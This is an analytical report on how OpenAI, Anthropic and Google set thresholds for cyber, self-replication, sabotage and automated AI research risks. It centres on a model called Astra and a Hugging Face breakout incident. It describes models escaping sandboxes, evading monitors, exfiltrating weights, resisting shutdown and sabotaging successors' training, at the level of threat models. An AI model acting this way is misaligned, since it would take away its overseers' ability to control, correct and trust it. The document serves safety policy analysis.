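| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code (best of four tries) | 99.2% | 68.7% |
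| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws in software like that used inside OpenAI | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete long attack scenarios (solved at least once) | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Some older tests are now too easy to be informative. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspects that the model's memory of old flaws inflated this result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but succeeded with a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two zero-day flaws.

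The most direct evidence for the Critical threshold came from experiments on widely used, hardened software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and common research tools, then supervised it without offering ideas or steering its research. Astra could also use the web and up to 64 subagents, helper agents that work on parts of the task.

In the first experiment, Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack. It succeeded after another 12 hours. In the second experiment, Astra took less than 12 hours to gain full control of an operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

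These times measure how long Astra ran, perhaps with dozens of subagents working at once, whereas a time horizon measures how long a skilled person would need. OpenAI does not give a human time for either experiment, so nobody can compare the results directly with the institute's 20-hour attack.

Irregular's results were more mixed. In Irregular's tests, Astra carried out zero-day attacks affecting browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but it had no success against fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI may have succeeded where Irregular did not because it gave the model more time and more subagents. The two teams may also have meant different things by "hardened".

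Astra was also not very reliable at staying hidden. In Irregular's set of shorter tasks, it had a perfect success rate on every type of challenge except evasion, where it succeeded 52% of the time. In the long scenarios it succeeded 59% of the time on average, though it solved nearly all of them at least once. The share solved at least once matters most for an attacker who can retry without limit and without being noticed. Alert defenders would push an attacker's success rate below 59%.

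It is unclear whether this evidence meets OpenAI's definition of Critical. Astra clearly found and exploited unknown flaws with very little human help. Whether it could do so in "many" hardened critical systems is less clear, since OpenAI describes only two expert-led targets and Irregular found a limit. The tests also provide less evidence about the second way of reaching Critical, because breaking into a browser in a laboratory is only one part of planning and executing a novel attack on an organization.

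OpenAI's public summary is looser than the threshold. The company wrote that Astra could exploit flaws in many "well-protected systems" "without a person guiding each step", but the threshold requires that the systems be critical and that there be no human intervention. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, describing the model in almost the same words as the summary. Under the threshold's strict wording, the case for Critical is good but incomplete. Still, OpenAI treats its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do, and if it had waited for proof across many critical systems, it would have applied the safeguards too late.

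### How OpenAI handled Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. It was introducing stricter security controls for its more capable models and pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

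At the Critical threshold, the *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework sets out detailed safeguards for High but leaves the Critical standard to be written later.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development of Astra until it had the right safeguards, and described this as what the framework required. Some training continued, so development did not halt entirely.

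On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many other Astra workloads were also waiting for stronger security, but some training and evaluation had met the new requirements and gone ahead.

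OpenAI later explained that the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident and was meant to make the training infrastructure more secure. The threshold's clearest separate effect was that Astra's other internal work had to meet stricter controls from 7 August. Because the accident and the capability finding came within weeks of each other, it is hard to know how much OpenAI would have stopped for the finding alone.

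OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, and most of the disruption was over by the time it formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model broadly two days later, but planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first.

Whether OpenAI followed its framework depends on two questions of interpretation, the first of which is when the obligation began. If it began only with the formal designation, OpenAI had almost a month to prepare and little left to halt. But OpenAI's practice is to act when it can't rule out that a threshold has been reached, and by that standard the obligation began on 7 August.

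The second question is what it means to have "specified" safeguards. On a lenient reading, a developer can resume each piece of work once it has written suitable controls for it, which is roughly what OpenAI did. On a strict reading, all development should stop until the Critical standard is complete. On 18 August, OpenAI was still describing requirements that it had "defined and started implementing", while some Astra training continued. The lenient reading makes sense for safety because working under tight controls helps to test them. But it also lets the company decide, one workload at a time, whether its controls are good enough.

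OpenAI has defended both its caution and its decision to proceed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". The article also reports that Anthropic saw no need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. By 1 September, OpenAI was arguing that Astra's safeguards met its framework's test of sufficiently minimizing the risk of severe harm.

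OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework, and Constantin reported that the company no longer thought the framework fitted the systems it was building. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) points out that most of the framework dates from 2023, when models at the Critical level were still hypothetical.

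The Hugging Face incident exposed a more basic problem with relying on thresholds. If a developer applies a safeguard only after it recognizes a capability, it will not apply that safeguard when it underestimates the model. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke out because, as chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told the press, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

When OpenAI released Astra, the evidence on its safeguards was mixed. In tests modelled on the incident, Astra never tried to break into the surrounding systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried in 56% of cases. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that it could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI therefore relied heavily on Astra having no tendency to misbehave in ways its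 monitors might miss.

### Whether defenders can adapt

People sometimes argue that cyber capability needs less protection than biological capability because defenders can adapt. A company can send out a software patch worldwide in days, whereas a vaccine takes much longer to develop, produce and give to people. A model that finds flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's maintainers.

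Google makes a limited version of this argument about the theft of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. It accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal a model with strong cyber capability, but argues that automated defence and wider social adaptation could limit the damage, so very costly security is probably not justified.

Google recommends security level "2+" for both cyber and biology, but for different reasons. Defences against biological and similar weapons are hard to build, but the groups that would gain most from the model are unlikely to be skilled at stealing it. In cyber, the thieves may be very skilled, but defenders have a better chance of coping. Google designed the additional measures in level 2+ mainly against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, so for cyber it accepts some risk of theft by the highly skilled actors it identifies.

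OpenAI doesn't set weaker requirements for cyber either. Its rule about halting development at the Critical level is the same for both subjects. At the High level it requires more for cyber, because large-scale internal use also needs safeguards against a misaligned model.

How much adaptation helps depends on how quickly the damage occurs. For a series of separate attacks, the total is roughly

$$\text{total damage} = r \times L \times T$$

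where *r* is the number of successful attacks per week, *L* is the loss from each and *T* is the number of weeks before defenders close the flaws. Suppose a thief with a stolen model manages five successful attacks a week and each costs $200 million. If defenders need four weeks, the damage is $4 billion. If they need a year, it is $52 billion. Both figures are below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, and faster patching clearly pays off.

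A later patch could not undo a self-spreading attack's damage if it reached $200 billion in the first weekend. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes an attack that spreads by itself through a widely deployed system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system with "multibillion-dollar consequences". Those consequences would be far too small to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm unless "multibillion" means hundreds of billions.

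Patches also take time to reach the systems that need them. OpenAI reported the flaws found in its expert-led experiments to the software's maintainers and had Astra write patches, but it withheld the product names because some systems might remain unpatched. Delays are likely to be worst in industrial equipment, which operators can't easily shut down for an update.

Defenders also need access to the capability before attackers have it. Under its default safeguards, Astra completed only 2.4% of tests that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. It completed 92% for users of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for approved defenders. Axios also reported that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Someone who stole the weights could remove such restrictions. Giving more defenders the unrestricted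 version would narrow the gap, but it would also create more accounts for attackers to compromise.

The argument is strongest when defenders get better models first and keep getting them, because a stolen model improves little unless the thief can train it further. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. If that happens, a stolen model could lose much of its value within months, and the main danger would come before defenders caught up.

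Adaptation offers much less protection if the target is the AI developer. A misaligned model that broke into its developer's systems might disable the monitors or copy its own weights elsewhere. Fixing the flaw it exploited would stop the next intrusion but would not recover the copied weights.

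## Thresholds for self-replication and loss of control

Autonomous replication is an AI model's ability to copy its weights out of its developer's systems, get computers to run on and money to pay for them, and avoid being shut down. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all once had a threshold that covered this ability, but by September 2025 none of them did. Anthropic and Google now have thresholds for sabotage and for evading oversight, which are harder to test and depend partly on how a company uses its models.

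### Anthropic's trigger of 2023

In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic named misuse and "autonomy and replication" as two sources of catastrophic risk. It grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. A model needed level 3 safeguards if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate. If a model met either condition before those safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to pause training.

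The replication test consisted of tasks that a competent but not world-class expert could finish in 2 to 8 hours each. Anthropic listed five as placeholders:

- setting up a fake copy of Anthropic's own service that stole customers' access keys
- building a program that spread across a small network of almost undefended machines
- training a hidden behaviour into an open model
- breaking into a deliberately flawed service
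- adding a feature to a package of web software

A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it set off the trigger if it passed at least half of the tasks. This was a very lenient standard. If *p* is the chance of success on a single try, the chance of passing a task is

$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

which reaches 50% when *p* is only about 6.7%. A model that failed 14 times out of 15 therefore had an even chance of passing. Anthropic was lenient on purpose. It expected that developers could easily improve a model that succeeded 10% of the time, and it wanted the alarm to sound well before the danger arrived.

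The tasks measured replication only indirectly. Adding a feature to web software is ordinary programming. Only the spreading program made copies, and it copied a small agent that sent requests to Anthropic's servers, not the model itself. Anthropic could have stopped such an agent by refusing its requests. The testers also supplied funded cloud accounts, so the model didn't have to earn money to pay for them.

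Anthropic expected that a model at this level could neither get past even simple protections on its weights nor survive in the real world. The level 3 security measures were mainly meant to stop people from stealing and misusing the model, but Anthropic also saw a small risk that a stolen model could survive and spread after further improvements. It left real-world replication to a rough sketch of level 4, where a model could replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely, though people could still stop it with a focused effort.

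### How replication lost its threshold

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the trigger with a checkpoint, the ability to carry out "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks" without help. The tasks were the same length but no longer had to be steps towards replication. Reaching the checkpoint no longer automatically triggered the level 3 safeguards. Instead, Anthropic would run more tests, describe the necessary safeguards in more detail and aim to have level 3 security fully or nearly in place.

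The checkpoint's main purpose was to rule out that a model had reached a new threshold for automated AI research, since a model that can't do a day's programming can't replace a researcher. Replication appeared only in brackets, as an example of another capability that might deserve similar attention.

Anthropic said it had originally included replication in "an attempt to establish some threshold" while it learned more about the threats. It had since concluded that the levels of replication ability it first considered did not require level 3 safeguards. This is a good reason to drop a test for early signs of replication, but it does not apply to the much stronger ability in the level 4 sketch, which Anthropic had never turned into a threshold.

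Anthropic had stopped using the placeholder tasks by then. It disclosed that it had switched to what it considered a stronger test of the same 2-to-8-hour benchmark, and that its policy could be read as requiring a formal update first. The current policy contains neither the trigger nor the checkpoint.

In April 2025, OpenAI split the Model Autonomy category from its earlier framework into three. Self-improvement became a Tracked Category, while Long-range Autonomy and Autonomous Replication and Adaptation became Research Categories. OpenAI judged the threat models for these two immature but did not specify what a mature one would contain. It promised to keep working on threat models and tests for both, and said that either could qualify for tracking later.

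Google's first framework, from May 2024, had an autonomy level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run and sustain copies of itself on rented hardware. Google had removed that level by version 3.0, in September 2025. Google's list of past versions gives dates for the first three but no reasons for the changes between them.

### What replication requires

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tests four abilities that a replicating system would need. The table compares it with Anthropic's placeholder tasks, which covered only some of these abilities.

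| Ability | What the system must do | Anthropic's tasks of 2023 | What the institute found in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting resources | Obtain money and accounts, and pass identity checks | Stealing access keys, but with cloud accounts already funded | Models struggled with identity checks |
| Getting the weights | Copy its own model files out of a secure system | None | Models succeeded against simple security |
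| Copying onto computers | Find machines and start a working copy | A spreading program on undefended machines | Models could rent cloud machines and write self-spreading programs |
| Persisting | Keep the copies running despite failures and shutdowns | The program had to outlast its first two machines | Models struggled to set up robust, lasting copies |

The best model in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. For the hardest versions of the tasks, that fell to 9 of the 20 groups. As with Anthropic's old test, an even chance within ten tries could mean a success rate of only about 7% per try. Retrying is realistic for some steps, such as applying for cloud accounts, but much less so for stealing weights, because one failed attempt could alert the security team.

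Later in 2025, the institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that success on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. It cautioned that the tests used controlled, simplified settings and that success did not mean a model could replicate under real conditions.

An average score is also a poor guide to whether a model can replicate. A model that always succeeded at three of the four abilities and never at the fourth would score 75% and still be unable to replicate. The weakest ability therefore matters most. In *RepliBench*, models did worst at identity checks and persistence, where a real system would face banks, cloud companies and people trying to shut it down.

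The strongest evidence from 2026 is about getting out of a secure system, and it comes from Astra's tests against software like OpenAI's own and from the Hugging Face breach. It suggests that simple security is no longer much of an obstacle for the best models, but it shows little about whether they could pay for servers or keep copies running for months.

### What OpenAI counts as replication

OpenAI's replication category covers the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. The model may do this on its own initiative or because someone told it to, but it must do so "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". Those categories cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement, so this condition excludes many agents that people would most naturally describe as replicating.

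| Agent | Does it count? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for servers with the proceeds of simple scams, keeps its copies alive and does severe harm | Yes | It meets every condition |
| Does the same harm but breaks into servers to host its copies | No | Hacking belongs to the cybersecurity category |
| Earns money legally, spreads and resists shutdown, but does little damage | No | Its illegal acts, if any, do not cause severe harm |
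| Spreads while redesigning itself to become more capable | No | It relies on self-improvement |

The exclusion stops OpenAI from counting the same danger twice. A hacking agent should already concern the people who enforce the cyber thresholds.

This works only if the agent hacks well enough to reach a cyber threshold. An agent that spread by using well-known weaknesses in poorly protected machines might not reach High, which OpenAI describes in terms of reasonably hardened targets and operationally relevant vulnerabilities. The exclusion could be read as applying to any use of hacking, in which case this agent would reach neither threshold, or only to hacking skill at the High level or above, in which case the agent would still count as replicating.

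OpenAI's replication category describes an agent that survives without breaking into computers. The exclusion of hacking has also become more important as models have improved. Astra is extremely good at breaking into computers, and a copy of it that was trying to survive would have strong reason to do so.

Requiring severe harm creates a different problem. The third agent in the table might do far too little damage to qualify, but if nobody could shut it down, people would already have lost control of it. By the time it did enough damage to qualify, it might be much harder to stop.

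The only potential response OpenAI lists for this category is to convert it into a Tracked Category. It would therefore have to write the High and Critical thresholds at that point, when a model might already be able to replicate itself.

### Long actions tied to a named harm

OpenAI's Long-range Autonomy category covers a model's ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions "sufficient to realize a 'High' threat model", such as a cyberattack. This ability includes deceiving people when necessary for the plan, so a test of programming alone would measure only part of it.

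The definition sets no minimum task length. It would cover a model that planned and carried out a major cyberattack on its own initiative, but not one that spent three weeks building accounting software by itself, because accounting software is not a High threat. This sensibly avoids treating every competent programming agent as dangerous. Anthropic's 2024 checkpoint instead specified a task length and was not tied to any particular harm.

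To reach OpenAI's category, a model needs both autonomy and the skills for the harmful act. The category therefore mostly changes how OpenAI handles models that are already dangerous for another reason. OpenAI lists a potential response, which is a "misalignment" safeguards report for models with High or Critical capability in a Tracked Category. In this report, OpenAI assesses its protections against a model that might cause the harm by itself. One acceptable argument is that the model can't carry out the harmful act autonomously, but this becomes harder to argue as models improve.

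### Sabotage from inside the company

An AI system can reach Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems without escaping. The threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge, if these together make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

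A system inside an AI company could, for example, pass its goals on to its successors during their training. It could also distort the evidence the company uses to decide whether those successors are safe. The sabotage might not cause visible harm for years. Anthropic expects that the same danger could later arise in governments.

This threshold appears in a table headed "Capability or usage threshold", so how a company uses a model matters as well as what the model can do. Suppose a company uses a model only to answer customers' questions, then lets the same model edit the company's training code and relies on it to check other models' work. The company may have moved the model across the threshold without changing its weights, and could move it back by withdrawing the access. For biological weapons, by contrast, whether a model reaches the threshold depends on how much it could help an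 attacker, whatever access its developer gives it.

Risk also depends on whether staff would detect sabotage. Anthropic notes that sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed to be irreversible. Staff can usually repair damage they discover in time. A capable model under close supervision might therefore pose less risk than a weaker model whose work nobody checks. An outside evaluator with access only to the models could not tell which posed more risk without also knowing who reviews the code each model writes and what each can change without approval.

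Anthropic had been moving towards this concern since at least May 2025, when it explained that its threat models for automated AI research generally involved "autonomous internal sabotage" and did not depend on anyone stealing the weights. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the research threshold it then used. But it found that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was becoming more difficult and more subjective than it would like, so it published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

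When a model reaches the sabotage threshold, Anthropic firmly commits only to publishing its assessment of the risk. It recommends that any developer in this position make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. Anthropic expects to be able to do so itself but does not guarantee it, partly because models may learn to detect and manipulate tests. It also promises to delay development in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead, but only if a model reaches its separate threshold for automated AI research.

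### Stealth and situational awareness at Google

In version 3.0 of its framework, Google assessed the same danger by what a model can work out and conceal. It described two levels of instrumental reasoning, meaning reasoning about how to reach a goal.

At Level 1, a model has enough situational awareness and stealth that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control if there are no additional safeguards. Situational awareness means working out relevant details of where and how the model is running, and stealth means getting around basic oversight. At Level 2, Google cannot rule this out even when monitoring the model's relevant outputs, including its written reasoning.

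Google suggested automatic monitoring of a model's reasoning at Level 1. It had no safeguard to suggest for Level 2, where research was continuing. It called both levels illustrative and set no criteria for accepting the risk of a model that reached them.

In version 3.1, Google renamed Level 1 "Stealth and Situational Awareness", kept its wording almost unchanged, and added a response procedure. When a model reaches this level, Google periodically assesses the remaining risk of misalignment and adds safeguards if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable. Version 3.1 has no counterpart to Level 2, the point at which monitoring a model's reasoning is no longer enough.

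Google's definition depends less than Anthropic's on what a model has access to. A model could reach the Stealth and Situational Awareness level before Google used it for anything sensitive. But the definition refers to "basic" oversight without describing it, so a developer with stronger ordinary monitoring might place the same model below that level.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework requires an assessment before any "high-risk internal deployment", such as using a model to build internal security infrastructure or automate AI research. In version 3.0, the equivalent rule for research capabilities covered "large scale" internal deployments. The new wording is better suited to sabotage, because the risk depends more on what a model can access than on how many copies are running. For example, one copy with control over security systems could be more dangerous than a thousand copies that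 summarize meetings.

Google can also accept the risk if it judges a model very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. This makes sense in principle, since a model that could deceive its overseers may have no tendency to do so. But the level is meant for models that are good at recognizing their situation and avoiding oversight, and these are the models most able to behave well only when they suspect a test.

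OpenAI has no High or Critical threshold for this kind of sabotage. Its closest equivalent is another Research Category, Undermining Safeguards, which covers deception, collusion with the models that supervise a system, and hidden flaws that a model plants in the code of its own safeguards. If OpenAI discovers that a model with High or Critical capability in another area is able or inclined to do these things, it expects the argument for the model's safeguards to remain valid regardless.

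### OpenAI's framework for regulators

OpenAI addresses loss of control more directly in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of 2026, which defines it as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition includes a model evading the controls of a developer or user, and autonomous acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them. OpenAI divides the relevant capabilities into three tiers.

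| Tier | Skill at long tasks | Ability to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks, but below expert level | Deceives in narrow situations when testers prompt it heavily |
| 2 | Roughly equals an expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades many kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its reasoning |
| 3 | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control |

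One of OpenAI's examples for Tier 3 is a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures", which amounts to replication, though OpenAI doesn't use the word here. Tier 3 also describes superhuman skill and near-perfect stealth, but a model might not need either to survive. Computer worms have spread across the world without any intelligence, and an agent could plausibly keep itself running with the skills of a good systems administrator and a competent fraudster. A model with those skills might be able to replicate while still in Tier 1 or Tier 2.

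Another problem is that each tier combines skill and deception. A model could equal experts at long tasks but be poor at evading monitors, or the reverse, and OpenAI does not explain how it would classify either. Astra, for example, evades monitors only occasionally, which falls short of the reliable evasion in Tier 2, however skilled it is at long tasks.

OpenAI applies the framework mainly to released models, and to internal use only in some cases, for risks from getting around oversight. Within that scope, if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further measures. How much this rule restrains OpenAI depends on what it judges to be acceptable risk, which the exploratory tiers do little to settle.

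### Whether replication should have a binding threshold

The evidence since 2023 supports Anthropic's decision to abandon its original trigger. By 2025 the best models were scoring above 60% on the institute's replication tests, which suggests they would probably have passed half of Anthropic's easier placeholder tasks. Yet the institute did not claim that they could replicate in the real world. Under that trigger, Anthropic would have had to justify its strictest safeguards of the time by citing a danger that its models did not yet pose, and most of those safeguards concerned theft by humans.

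A broader argument for demotion is that replication does little harm by itself. An escaped agent that ran a small fraud business to pay for its servers would be a nuisance. To kill thousands of people, it would have to use a weapon or attack critical infrastructure, and developers already watch for those abilities. On this view, a separate replication threshold would add work without covering any new route to catastrophe.

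This argument is weak because escape removes the safeguards attached to the other thresholds. A developer can block dangerous requests, close a user's account or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it can do none of this to a copy running elsewhere. A capability that is tolerable behind those protections could be much more dangerous in a system that nobody can switch off. OpenAI's definition leaves out this interaction because it covers only the harm the agent could do without any of the tracked capabilities.

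Sabotage arguably deserves more attention than escape. A misaligned model inside an AI company has free computing power, privileged access and a chance to influence its successors, whereas an escaped copy has to pay for its computers and hide. If the model's aim were lasting influence, staying would often be the better plan.

That argument supports adding a sabotage threshold, which Anthropic has done, but the new threshold covers different cases. Suppose someone steals a model and tells it to spread. The copy has no access to its developer's training systems, and nobody inside the company relies on it, so it would fall outside the main concern of Anthropic's sabotage threshold even if it could survive indefinitely. Anthropic recognized a version of this danger in 2023, when it considered what a careless or malicious thief might do with a level 3 model.

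The case for tracking replication also compares well with the case for some risks OpenAI already tracks. Replication breaks down into concrete tasks, so it is easier to measure than many other dangers. Copies spread across several countries could be extremely difficult to remove, so the harm could be irremediable. The case is weakest on severity, where OpenAI fairly objects that threat models are immature. But OpenAI tracks self-improvement even though it calls the possible consequences "hard-to-predict", so uncertainty about the exact harm isn't enough reason to exclude replication.

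Raising the threshold would have been better. Anthropic's old sketch of level 4 already described a suitable one, which was a model's ability to replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown in the real world. A developer could test for this on an isolated network with simulated banks and cloud companies, where human defenders try to remove the copies. The model would have to complete the whole process, so a high average on separate tasks would not be enough. The test would be expensive, and a model might hide its ability, so a developer would still need some margin for error.

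Writing the threshold early would also give the developer time to prepare. OpenAI had to define its Critical cyber safeguards while Astra was already in training, but it could pause some of the work because it controlled the computers Astra ran on. If OpenAI waits to write a replication threshold until a model can replicate, it may not be able to pause, because the model could be running on computers OpenAI doesn't control.

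## Thresholds for automated AI research

Automated AI research is the only autonomy risk for which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have a threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic announced in an investor filing on 10 November 2026 that it had judged its own threshold to be met. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, rather than on what it had seen its current models do.

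### A threshold without a victim

The three developers worry that a model able to speed up AI research would make every other danger arrive sooner. Such a model harms nobody directly, and none of the developers names a victim, whereas a threshold for biological weapons involves an attacker, a weapon and people who would be harmed.

OpenAI fears that new capabilities and risks could appear too quickly for its oversight practices to identify and contain them. Google calls research capability a "cross-cutting risk factor" that could reduce society's ability to manage many kinds of AI risk. Anthropic expects that faster AI research could make all the other threats in its policy develop very quickly.

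Anthropic's threshold nominally covers research not only in AI but in any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics and weapons development. For now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, a focus it thinks suits current systems best and is easier to assess. A model that could automate weapons design but not AI research would therefore fit the general description without meeting either of Anthropic's tests.

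To see why speed matters, suppose that at the old pace a dangerous capability is 24 months away and the safeguard against it takes 18 months to build.

| Pace of AI progress | Months until the capability arrives | Months until the safeguard is ready | Months without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 24 | 18 | 0 |
| Doubled | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| Fivefold | 4.8 | 18 | 13.2 |

AI could speed up the safeguards too. If it also doubled the pace of defensive work, the safeguard would be ready in 9 months, 3 months before the capability arrived. Whether faster research is dangerous therefore depends on whether defence keeps up. Some defensive work probably can't. Hong and colleagues' volunteers spent eight weeks in the laboratory, and better code does not make cells grow faster. Legislatures and operators of industrial equipment also work at their own pace.

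OpenAI's High threshold is tied even less directly to a specific harm. OpenAI treats reaching it as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. By then, the company wants its large investments in safety research, operations and security to be well advanced, in preparation for the Critical threshold.

### Replacing researchers and speeding up research

Each developer has both a substitution test for whether AI could do the researchers' work and an acceleration test for whether AI progress has become faster.

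| Threshold | Kind of test | What has to be true | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Substitution | Models could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost | Its human staff |
| Anthropic | Acceleration | AI progress is at double the old rate, or Anthropic expects it to be, plausibly because of automation | Both the rate it would expect and the fastest extended rate without significant AI help |
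| OpenAI, High | Elements of both | The model has the same impact as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Substitution | A superhuman research-scientist agent exists | Human scientists |
| OpenAI, Critical | Acceleration | A generation of improvement takes one fifth of the time, sustainably for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 |
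| Google, automation level 1 | Substitution | The model can fully automate the work of any team improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Teams at Google |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | Acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster | Historical rates |

OpenAI calls its substitution test a leading indicator and its acceleration test a lagging one. In principle, evaluators could find that a model can replace researchers before anyone uses it that way, but they can observe an acceleration only after the research has happened.

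A developer could meet a test based on replacing researchers without meeting one based on doubling the pace of research, or the reverse. If the supply of computer chips limited experiments, a model could replace every researcher without doubling the pace. Another model could double the pace by making researchers more effective, without replacing any of them.

The substitution tests differ in strictness. Anthropic's test requires models that can replace its whole research staff. Google's phrase "any team of researchers" most naturally means whichever team one chooses, which is nearly as demanding. If the phrase meant at least one team, the level would be much easier to reach, because a company as large as Google probably has some team whose work is mostly routine. OpenAI's test requires an agent that is better than human scientists, but it doesn't specify how many of them the agent must replace.

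Google's acceleration level is also unusual because a model can reach it only by being used. The definition covers a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", so two identical copies could have a different status if one company had built its research around the model and another had not used it. The definition also includes no number, so Google would have to decide whether a 30% increase in pace was "substantial".

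### What the numbers mean

Anthropic explains its doubling with an example. Suppose that in an ordinary year a developer trains with 3 times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms make each unit of that power 3 times as effective. The combined "effective scale-up" is 9-fold. Double the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one, and two years at this pace give 9 × 9, or 81-fold. In general, if progress is *k* times as fast, then

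$$\text{effective scale-up in one year} = 9^{k}$$

Someone who took "double" to mean 18-fold would set a much weaker test, since 18-fold corresponds to progress only about 32% faster than 9-fold.

Automating research mainly improves algorithms and, at least at first, does not add data centres. The last column of the table shows how much algorithms would have to improve in a year if computing power kept growing only 3-fold.

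| Rate of progress | Effective scale-up in a year | Algorithmic improvement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9-fold | 3-fold |
| 1.5 times | 27-fold | 9-fold |
| 2 times (Anthropic) | 81-fold | 27-fold |
| 5 times (OpenAI, Critical) | 59,049-fold | 19,683-fold |

A 27-fold improvement equals three years of ordinary algorithmic progress. On Anthropic's illustrative figures, AI would therefore have to triple the pace of algorithmic research to double the overall pace of progress. The last row is only a rough translation, because OpenAI counts model generations instead of effective scale-up.

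OpenAI gives the step from its model o1 to o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the shortened time, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. The faster pace must also be sustainable for several months. If "several" means three to six, OpenAI would produce three to six generations while it waited for confirmation. At the old pace, those would have taken roughly 15 months to two and a half years. OpenAI could act earlier, but it would have to rely on a forecast that the pace would last.

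OpenAI's fivefold figure and Anthropic's twofold figure are not directly comparable because they have different baselines. OpenAI compares with a single year, 2024, whereas Anthropic's baseline covers at least three generations of models and excludes significant AI help. The more AI had already contributed by 2024, the faster OpenAI's baseline would be and the harder its test would be to meet.

### How much an automated researcher may cost

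Anthropic counts models as replacements only if they do the work at "competitive costs", which it defines as within a factor of 5. Google requires "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". OpenAI sets no cost limit.

Suppose a company pays its researchers $1 billion a year. An automated replacement could cost up to $5 billion and still meet Anthropic's condition, while Google's would require a cost close to $1 billion. If the cost of running the models halved every six months, it would take about 14 months to fall from $5 billion to $1 billion. Anthropic's higher limit could therefore provide more than a year of extra warning.

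Some cost limit makes sense, because an automated researcher that cost a thousand times as much as a human would do little to speed up a large laboratory. But a fixed limit doesn't account for the value of time. A company that expected to beat its rivals by a year might pay ten times the price of human labour, and a government might pay more. OpenAI's wording avoids this problem, but it also counts a superhuman agent that is too expensive to use.

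### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic added its first research threshold in October 2024, for systems that could significantly advance AI development. It thought such systems might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields.

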